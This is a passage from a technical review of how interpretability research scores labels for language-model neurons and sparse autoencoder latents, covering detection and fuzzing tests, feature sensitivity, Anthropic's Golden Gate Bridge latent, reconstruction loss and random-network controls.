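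The researchers looked for false alarms by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, putting them into sentences and checking whether the neuron responded. They looked for misses by searching a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asking GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and left out the wrong or ambiguous ones.

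The neurons responded to 64% of the words and phrases that fit their labels (the labels' precision). Only 50% of the text that activated the neurons fit the labels (their recall). The F1 score, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels carried information about their own neurons. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday and not Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

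The labels could score highly despite these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test excerpts. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". All five of the strongest excerpts contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

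Among the 300 labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a label scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one scored 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested only labels near the top of the scale, so the score may still be informative over its full range.

Some of the errors depend on how a person reads the label. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a more exact medium, such as a programming language, might be better than English for writing labels.

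They also tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons in the way the labels suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researchers can record a neuron's value while the model reads "The year after 2000 is" and insert that value into the run with 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They made swaps like this in several tasks, including converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities.

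They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Instead, they swapped groups of different sizes, selected by the scores of the relevant labels, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activity followed the relevant words. On most tasks, the groups selected by label had about as much effect as the random groups, but neurons with labels about numbers had more. The groups selected by activity had much more effect on all tasks, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, and selecting by label missed them.

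This part of the test goes beyond what OpenAI claimed for the labels, since OpenAI had already said that they did not cover a neuron's effects. But the result does rule out using the labels to choose which neurons to edit. The same problem has reappeared with natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method in which one model describes an internal state in a few sentences and a second model tries to rebuild the state from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify a state without indicating what the state does, and that the rebuilding test rewards only the identification.

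### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders made the labelling problem larger, because they can have millions of latents. They also made correlation less suitable. A latent is silent on nearly all text, so most of what a label has to predict is whether the latent is active at all, and its exact strength matters less. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treated each label as a yes-or-no test. They proposed several scores, of which two are now common:

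- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and a whole passage, and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing.** The model reads the label and a passage in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether these are the tokens that activate the latent.

Fuzzing and detection scores are sensitive to different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to the word "return" only in texts about investments, and its label is "the word 'return'". The label scores well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token whenever the latent is active. It scores lower on detection if the test includes passages about people returning home.

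Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 for 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 70B, compared with $18,700 for simulating each token separately. They asked people to rate how well 81 labels fit passages that activated the latents. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper scores correlated with people's ratings about as well as simulation.

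Both scores are now routine. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied them to 540 latents, using 50 active and 50 inactive examples for each. Labeling and scoring together cost about $50.

Paulo and colleagues used scoring methods that needed less computation, which let them test labels written from the strongest examples alone. They tested more than 500 latents on 100 active and 100 inactive passages each, taking ten active passages from each tenth of the latent's activity range. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and rarely matched inactive passages, but they failed to match many weakly active ones. Labels written from the whole range matched more of the weakly active passages, a difference that a test using only the strongest passages would not have shown. Some of these labels, however, were too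 broad to mean much.

A low score can also mean that the label describes what activates the latent, when the latent's effect on the model's output would be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma that makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, little better than guessing, because the texts that activate it have no simple theme in common, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next.

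### High scores for rare latents

Most of these tests use equal numbers of active and inactive examples, while in ordinary text a latent is inactive almost all the time. This difference greatly affects what a score means.

Suppose a label matches 90% of the tokens on which a latent is active and 5% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, it is right 92.5% of the time. But suppose the latent is active on only one token in 1,000, roughly how often Arabic appeared in the text that Bricken and colleagues used. In a million tokens, the label then matches 900 of the 1,000 active ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 inactive ones. The latent is active on only 900 of those 50,850 matches, or under 2%.

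| How often the latent is active | Score on a balanced test | Flagged tokens that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 2 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 1 token in 100 | 92.5% | 15.4% |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 92.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 92.5% | 0.2% |

In the third row, a flagged token is about 18 times as likely as an average one to activate the latent, so the label is somewhat informative. But anyone who used the label to predict that the latent is active on a flagged token would nearly always be wrong.

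A balanced score also rises little when a label improves enough to fix this. If the neuron is active on one in 1,000 tokens, the label would have to flag about 0.09% of inactive tokens, instead of 5%, for half of its flags to be correct. That would cut its wrong flags by a factor of more than 50 but raise its balanced score only from 92.5% to 95%.

One hundred inactive examples are also too few to reliably reveal such small error rates. A label that wrongly flags 1% of inactive tokens has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. If only one token in 1,000 is active, only about 8% of the label's flags would be right.

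The choice of inactive examples matters as well as their number. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and colleagues work, noted in a blog post that random inactive examples are a weak test of precision. A random passage is usually so far from the label's subject that even an imprecise label would not fit it. For the invented "legal language" latent, insurance letters and university regulations would be a harder test than recipes and football reports.

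### Scoring without a label

A label may score badly because the latent has no clear theme or because the label describes a clear theme poorly. Lee and colleagues raised the average score for the same random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 by changing the format of the input from which GPT-3.5 wrote the labels. Instead of the long list of tokens and activations, they gave it the plain text followed by its most strongly activating tokens. When GPT-4 wrote the labels, the format made no significant difference.

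EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) raises this problem and tests latents without labels. In its intruder test, a language model reads five short passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper averages results across ten levels of activation strength, so a latent with a theme only among its strongest examples would lose points.

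The result still needs a cut-off before anyone can call a latent interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and sets a minimum accuracy of 50%. The accompanying code also records a weaker criterion, which requires only that accuracy be significantly better than guessing, and 61 of the latents meet it. A typical latent had 42 trials, and 14 correct answers, or one in three, would be enough for it to count as interpretable under the weaker criterion.

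The intruder test also checks much the same thing as the BERT annotators did: whether a set of passages has something in common. Random directions in BERT passed the annotators' check 82% of the time. They might well pass the intruder test too if all the passages came from one collection, although sampling weaker activations makes the test harder. The intruder test also uses no label, so there is nothing to check against new kinds of text.

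### Latents that stay silent

Examples that activate a latent don't show the cases where it should have activated but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these cases directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They call a latent sensitive if it reliably activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

For each latent, the sensitivity test gives a language model 15 short passages that activate the latent, ten of them from its strongest examples. The model gets no label and is asked to write ten similar passages. The sensitivity score is the share of these new passages that activate the latent. For example, a sensitive latent whose examples are all about watermelons should also activate on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

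Testing without a written label matters more for latents than it did for neurons. A neuron is part of the network, so any mismatch between it and its label is an error in the label. A latent is an approximation that the autoencoder has learned, and it can fail to respond where it should, so a test that relies on a written label can't distinguish a bad label from a bad latent.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from an autoencoder for Gemma with about a million latents. They tested 2,061 after excluding those that were too rarely active or needed more context than a short passage provides. Most were sensitive. But of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, which an ordinary label test would rate as excellent, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (about 2%) that responded to a fifth or fewer. The excluded latents might do better or worse.

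To check whether the language model had simply written poor imitations, the researchers showed people 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent, mixed with genuine examples and passages written for other latents. The readers judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's known examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and found only one of the 62 unrelated. Most of the failures therefore came from latents not activating on text that resembled their known examples.

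One known cause is absorption, which Chanin and co-authors described in 2024. According to Tian and colleagues, it arises when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to switch off the mathematics latent whenever the algebra latent is active.

A small example shows why this lowers the loss. Suppose the network represents mathematics along the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the subject is algebra, so a passage on algebra produces the activation (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, both latents have the value 1 and the penalty is 2. If the algebra latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it covers both mathematics and algebra. It can then reconstruct the activation equally well on its own with a value of about 1.41, while the mathematics latent stays at zero, so the penalty is lower.

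The mathematics latent still responds to geometry, statistics and arithmetic, so someone who reads its examples will reasonably label it "mathematics" and have no way to see that algebra is missing. A detection test finds the gap only if its inactive passages include algebra, which random passages seldom do. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script may be a real case. It had gaps at the prefix "al-", where a second latent responded instead.

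Absorption might make larger autoencoders less sensitive, because they have more room for specific latents. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, though they didn't establish that absorption was the reason. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven autoencoder designs they compared, including one designed to avoid the problems of larger sizes. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that autoencoders with more latents get higher label scores. A researcher who chooses an autoencoder by its label scores may therefore get latents that are easier to describe but more often fail to activate on text that fits the description.

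## What six papers checked before calling their features interpretable

When Tian and colleagues published their test for silent latents in 2025, researchers had already been calling latents interpretable for two years, usually based on other checks. Six influential papers from 2023 to 2026 differ in what they mean by "interpretable" and in how they test for it.

### What each paper was looking for

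Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) wanted to replace polysemantic neurons with units that people can describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they judged latents by autointerpretation, the procedure OpenAI had used to label and score GPT-2's neurons. Their latents scored higher than the units that comparable methods produced. "Interpretable" here means having a high label score, so the result shares the weaknesses of that score.

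Bricken and colleagues wanted a description of the inputs that activate a latent, and it had to make sense on varied text, including text written to test it. They also wanted a description of what the latent does to the model's output, and the two descriptions had to agree. For example, a latent for Arabic script should be active on Arabic text and make the model more likely to write Arabic.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. For a few latents with straightforward meanings, they tried to show that the concept is present when the latent is active (specificity) and that the latent affects the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept. Bricken and colleagues had also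 tried to show that the latent is active when the concept is present (sensitivity).

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They proposed several measures of an autoencoder's quality, including whether it recovers features that researchers expected to find, whether the activity of its latents can be explained, and whether each latent affects only a small part of the output. Of these, explainability is the closest to "interpretable". Narrow effects are easier to describe than broad ones, but a latent with narrow effects can still have the wrong label.

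Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how units work together to produce one answer. They drew attribution graphs, which show which units are active on a prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the output. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes one of their cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, and the model had to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a condition the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed the units for pre-eclampsia, the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of an alternative diagnosis. In this work, a unit is interpretable if a reader can follow its role in the computation.

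That reading takes human judgement. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automated way to describe attribution graphs, notes that people interpreted the graphs by hand in a well-known case where the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers have since found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not depend on a single model.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the model's vocabulary instead of a trained autoencoder. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They calculate how a small change to an activation would alter the model's final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

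$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every token. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation, and then this last step, gives a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that show up in this list verbalizable.

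With this method, nobody has to guess a label from examples, because each direction already corresponds to a word. But the word describes an average effect and can be ambiguous. An activation along the direction for "bank" could concern money or a river, and the list would show "bank" either way. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and that its readings are largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

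| Paper | What makes a unit interpretable | Who or what judges it | Evidence that it affects the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huben and colleagues | A label predicts its activity | A language model | Search for the latents responsible for a behaviour |
| Bricken and colleagues | People can describe its inputs and effects, and the two agree | One author, and Claude | Removing latents or fixing them at a high value |
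| Templeton and colleagues | Its concept is present when it is active, and its effects fit | Mainly Claude 3 Opus | Amplifying, reversing or removing latents |
| Gao and colleagues | Its activity can be explained | Measures applied to the autoencoder | A measure of how narrow the effects are |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Its role in producing an answer makes sense | Researchers reading graphs | Suppressing units and watching the answer |
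| Gurnee and colleagues | It disposes the model to say a particular word | A fixed calculation | Swapping or removing directions |

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the Gemma latent for words about reputation would rate poorly by Huben and colleagues' standard, but it is easy to describe by its effects.

### How they sampled and judged latents

Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. made the same kind of claim about latents, so their checks are easy to compare. Both teams closely studied a few latents chosen because they were easy to analyse, then tested a random sample.

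The random sample in the earlier paper came from an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Bricken and colleagues first left out 168 latents that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were very rarely active and behaved oddly. One author then scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team thought its own earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, so it split each unit's activity into 11 ranges, from barely active to maximal, to be scored separately. In total, he scored 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

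The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median range for latents scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The difference is large, and the sampling avoids the main fault of the earlier work on neurons. But the scores depend on one person's judgement, and the BERT annotators differed widely in how many patterns they saw.

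Bricken and colleagues used Claude to repeat the comparison on a larger scale. Claude wrote a label for each latent and predicted the latent's activity on 60 new nine-token excerpts, half of them drawn from across the latent's range of activity. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. Bricken and colleagues also gave Claude the label and asked which tokens the latent would make the model more likely to write next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The second test is informative because the labels were based on the inputs that activate a latent, and the autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs.

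Bricken and colleagues checked three latents besides the Arabic one against rules that recognised the concept without human or model judgement. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew script and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the rule, which also matched hexadecimal, a different code for which the autoencoder had a separate latent. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that a poor score on this test can come from either the rule or the latent, just as a poor label score can have two causes.

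They then trained a second language model from a different seed and trained an autoencoder on it. Each of the four latents had a counterpart in the second autoencoder, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. As a random control, they also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the first model with its weights shuffled.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus labeled each one and predicted its activity from the label, and the predictions were again significantly more accurate for latents. The researchers also looked for neurons that duplicated the latents. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

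A random sample of 100 is enough to show that latents are more interpretable than neurons on average, but it provides much less information about the exceptions. Even if all 100 latents passed a test, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 failures in an autoencoder with a million latents, so anyone relying on a particular latent has to test it individually.

| Check | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
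|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 412 activity ranges from 162 latents and neurons, plus a larger automated test | 100 latents and 100 neurons |
| Judge | One author, working blind, and Claude | Claude 3 Opus, with some ratings checked by hand |
| Specificity | Rules for four chosen latents; scores for the random sample | Ratings of about 1,000 activations for each of four chosen latents; ratings for random latents |
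| Sensitivity | Correlation with the same four rules | A basic check on one latent |
| Random control | Yes, a model with shuffled weights | Not reported |
| Retraining | A second model and autoencoder from a new seed | Not reported; compared autoencoders of three sizes |
| Interventions | Yes | Yes |

The later paper therefore studies a larger model but checks its features less thoroughly. This may be partly because training a second Claude 3 Sonnet from a new seed is hardly practical. Retraining the smallest autoencoder, or running it on shuffled weights, would have taken much less compute.

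### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in these papers comes from the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

To measure the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it, across all strengths. Claude 3 Opus rated how well each one matched the label, from 0 (the bridge was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identified the words that activated the latent). Strong activations matched the label very well, but weak ones often did not. The mismatches included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions elsewhere.

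Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weak activations and do not choose between them. The model might use a low value to represent that the bridge is only loosely relevant, the autoencoder might have learned a direction slightly different from the model's own, or the label might be a little too narrow. They argue that strong activations matter more because those have the largest effect on the model. That is a fair reason to tolerate some noise, but the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the latent's strong activations.

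The ratings also covered only texts that activated the latent, so they could not reveal references to the bridge that the latent missed. A label that is too broad could still score well. For example, "famous landmarks" would fit every text about the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wrongly implies that the latent should respond just as strongly to the Eiffel Tower.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased way to produce text about a concept, and because a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The latent was active on all the examples they show and had a higher average activation than any other latent.

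This is good evidence that the latent isn't tied to the English name. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence about the bridge is about the easiest case there is. The check doesn't cover a passing mention in a novel, a nickname, or a description like "the big orange bridge north of the city". It also doesn't give a rate, such as the share of references to the bridge that activate the latent. Templeton and colleagues left that to future work.

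The published checks don't show whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent fails to activate on some text about the bridge. Four other latents are also highly active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases containing "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. In some texts, these four might represent the bridge without the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Absorption, which can keep a mathematics latent from activating on algebra, would cause such failures.

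Templeton and colleagues then tested what the latent does by fixing it at ten times its highest observed value while Claude responded to prompts unrelated to the bridge. Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum made Claude mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

Steering of this kind provides evidence that reading the activating texts cannot. The label came only from texts that activate the latent, yet it correctly predicted what would happen when the researchers switched the latent on elsewhere. So the direction is connected to the model's ability to write about the bridge, and isn't just a pattern in the text that the autoencoder picked up. However, the latent never reaches ten times its maximum on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes at its normal strength. The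 experiment also doesn't measure sensitivity, since a latent that misses half of all references to the bridge could still steer the model towards writing about it.

A less famous latent in the same paper went through a better series of tests. It responded to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. That fits several labels, so Templeton and colleagues tried to tell them apart:

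- The latent also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python.
- It stayed silent on "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions, so it wasn't a detector of typos in general.
- It responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, which involve no typo at all.

Scaling Monosemanticity settled on the label "errors in code", and added that the latent probably doesn't cover every kind of error. Amplifying the latent on a correct program made the model predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have produced without the fault. The English sentence was the important test, because it is similar enough to the real examples to expose a slightly wrong label. The Golden Gate latent was not tested in a comparable way on texts that a nearly correct label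 would get wrong.

Templeton and colleagues also removed latents that were active at their normal strength, which comes closer to showing what the model uses. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among those whose removal most weakened the answer "Sacramento". The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active. Just three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, so a list of the most active would have missed most of the important ones. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and report that for some other prompts the same method found only latents for the input or the output, and no interesting intermediate steps.

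### What is lost in reconstruction

All of these checks concern latents that the autoencoder found. They don't measure how much of the model those latents cover, which is the question Bricken and colleagues say they are least able to answer.

The usual approach is to replace the activations of a layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, let the rest of the model run as normal, and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers compare the damage with what happens when they set the layer to zero:

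$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's average prediction loss, so lower is better. Bricken and colleagues report a share of 79% for the autoencoder they studied most closely, meaning that replacing the layer with its reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the layer did. Their largest autoencoder, which also had a weaker sparsity penalty, reached 94.5%.

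These percentages can make an autoencoder look better than it is, because they compare its effect with the severe damage of removing a layer. For example, suppose a hypothetical large model has a loss of 2.0. Zeroing the activations in the middle raises the loss to 10.0, and replacing them with reconstructions raises it to 2.2. The share recovered is 97.5%, but the remaining gap of 0.2 may be as large as the gap between that model and one trained with far less computing power, because loss falls slowly as training computing power increases. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-4 in which the damage was equivalent to a tenfold cut in computing power.

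The share recovered is also an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities are missing. Suppose the reconstruction destroys a behaviour that matters on one token in 100,000, and raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005, too little to notice. Yet the lost behaviour could be what matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model will behave badly in rare circumstances.

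The 79% recovered includes the contribution of every latent, even those that nobody can label, so it does not show that 79% has been explained. Bricken and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which a language model reads the labels and predicts the value of every latent, and researchers then run the original model on those predictions. They estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single 4,096-token text and 100,000 latents, at 2023 prices.

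Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They also looked for concepts that had no latent. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London and many of their streets, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest autoencoder.

Concepts that appeared more often in the data were more likely to get their own latent. An autoencoder with $N$ active latents was more likely than not to have one for a concept whose frequency was at least roughly one in $N$. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need around a billion active latents, and the largest autoencoder had 12 million. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, which might take much more computing power with their method than training the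 model did.

A reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If a model can represent deception through a combination of latents, the absence of a "deception" latent is no evidence that it doesn't represent deception.

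Attribution graphs have a similar limitation because they only approximate the model they describe, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes. Interventions on the original model, like the one in the pre-eclampsia case, help by checking the graph's prediction against what the model does, but only for one prompt at a time.

Huben and colleagues mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features could one day be used to guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously, and they present their work as a possible step towards this. None of the coverage figures above comes close to supporting such a guarantee.

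### Casper's criticism and the case for exploratory work

On the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out in May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a critical response, *Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024*. Earlier that month he had made ten predictions about what the paper would and wouldn't achieve. He praised the experiments but thought the paper fell short of his expectations. He had hoped for evidence that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods on practical tasks, rather than more demonstrations on selected examples. He was also beginning to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research might be better explained by "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look safe, than by practical safety work.

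The criticism concerns the last of the seven readings, usefulness. Templeton and colleagues had limited evidence on this. In a few cases they built a direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting the model's activations on examples without a concept from its activations on examples with it. They couldn't interpret these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases couldn't use them to steer the model as intended. However, they used only the few examples they had used to search for the latent, and such methods may need more. They say they had not rigorously compared their latents with other ways of steering.

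Defenders of the paper's presentation can cite the limits it states. Templeton and colleagues admit in the abstract that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for testing whether the features capture the model's computations. They write in the section on latents related to deception, bias and dangerous content that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. They add that their results could mislead if the autoencoder groups fine-grained concepts arbitrarily, or if a latent's effects differ from what the texts that activate it suggest, but say that they had seen no sign of either.

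A more general defence is that an early study may reasonably look for interesting cases before anyone knows how to measure them. In March 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published a note, listed on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, on why qualitative work may be more central to this field than to others. Both Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders present their hand-picked latents as proof that such latents exist. A few well-tested examples are enough to support that claim, even though the researchers chose them.

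I think this defence succeeds for the existence claim and for the charge that the limits were hidden.

It does not address Casper's main complaint, because an honest list of limits can't replace a comparison on a practical task. It also doesn't support the broader claim, among the paper's key results, that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models. That claim depends on the random sample of 100 latents, which was compared with neurons but had no random control.

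## Interpretable features found in random networks

Templeton and colleagues did not report how easy it would be to label latents from an untrained network. This matters because text itself contains patterns, and an autoencoder might find them in any network that passes its input along.

### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers had met a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to how a network classified it. They often judged these maps by eye. If the network classified a photo as a bird and the map outlined the bird, the map looked right.

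In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A map that explains how a network recognises birds should look different for a network that can't recognise them. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.

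Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient measures how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM applies gradients to a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, and a method that combines it with GradCAM both failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Edges often coincide with the outline of the main object, so such a map can look like a good explanation.

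Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value gave a less clear result. Suppose five pixels have the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, where the 1s form a shape, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0, 0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0, so the map shows the shape even though the gradients are meaningless. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the signs in these maps were soon unrelated to the original ones, but the bird in the input image was still visible in the maps.

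The reasoning behind a random control applies to any test. Suppose 90 of 100 latents from a trained network pass a test, and 88 of 100 from a random network also pass. Passing then multiplies the odds that a latent came from the trained network by only 90/88, or about 1.02. If 10 of the random latents had passed instead, passing would multiply the odds by 9.

If features from a random network score as high on interpretability as features from a trained one, the scores are no evidence that the trained network learned anything, but it may still have learned a great deal that the scores don't measure.

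This limit matters more for sparse autoencoders than for saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image from a trained network and a randomized one, and for the methods that failed, the two maps were the same. Autoencoders trained on a random network and on a trained one have different latents, and researchers compare only the two sets' scores. Matching scores therefore cast doubt on the scoring method, but not necessarily on the autoencoder.

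### Random versions of Pythia

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

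| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained model's average and spread | Random, with the trained model's average and spread |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random, with the trained model's average and spread |
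| Noise control | A new random list every time a token appears | Learned |

The noise control is used to check that the test can fail. In this control, the same word gets a different list of numbers each time it appears, so the activations contain no stable information about the text and a label should predict nothing.

Heap and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder for each version and layer they studied. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per dimension, and at most 32 latents could be active on any token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and then to run the fuzzing test, in which the model judges whether marked tokens fit a label.

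On the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise control scored close to chance. The detection test gave similar results. The random versions' reconstruction measures were also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. On the smallest model, the random versions had relatively low label scores, but their gap with the trained model narrowed as model size increased.

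Label scores also did not reflect a difference between good and bad autoencoders. For Pythia-1b, the researchers trained some very small autoencoders, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard autoencoders, but their label scores were about the same.

These results make a high average label score weaker evidence that a network learned the features in question. The papers by Huben and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues compare the label scores of latents with those of other units in the same trained network. Their finding that latents score higher still stands, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from training.

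Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The first version of their paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which is about the method. The new title is about the metrics and fits the evidence better.

### Latents for single tokens

The latents from the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues print a random sample of latents with the strongest examples for each, and nearly all of those from the random models centre on a single token, such as "papers", "tasks", "small" or "Fest". One latent's top examples share the token "Stark" and are about an orchestra in Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark.

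A reader who saw only Llama's labels could easily think that the random models contained abstract concepts. Llama described the "Stark" latent as responding to nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Another latent's top examples contain "Christian", as in Hans Christian Andersen and Christian leaders, but its label mentions proper nouns and words related to religion or technology.

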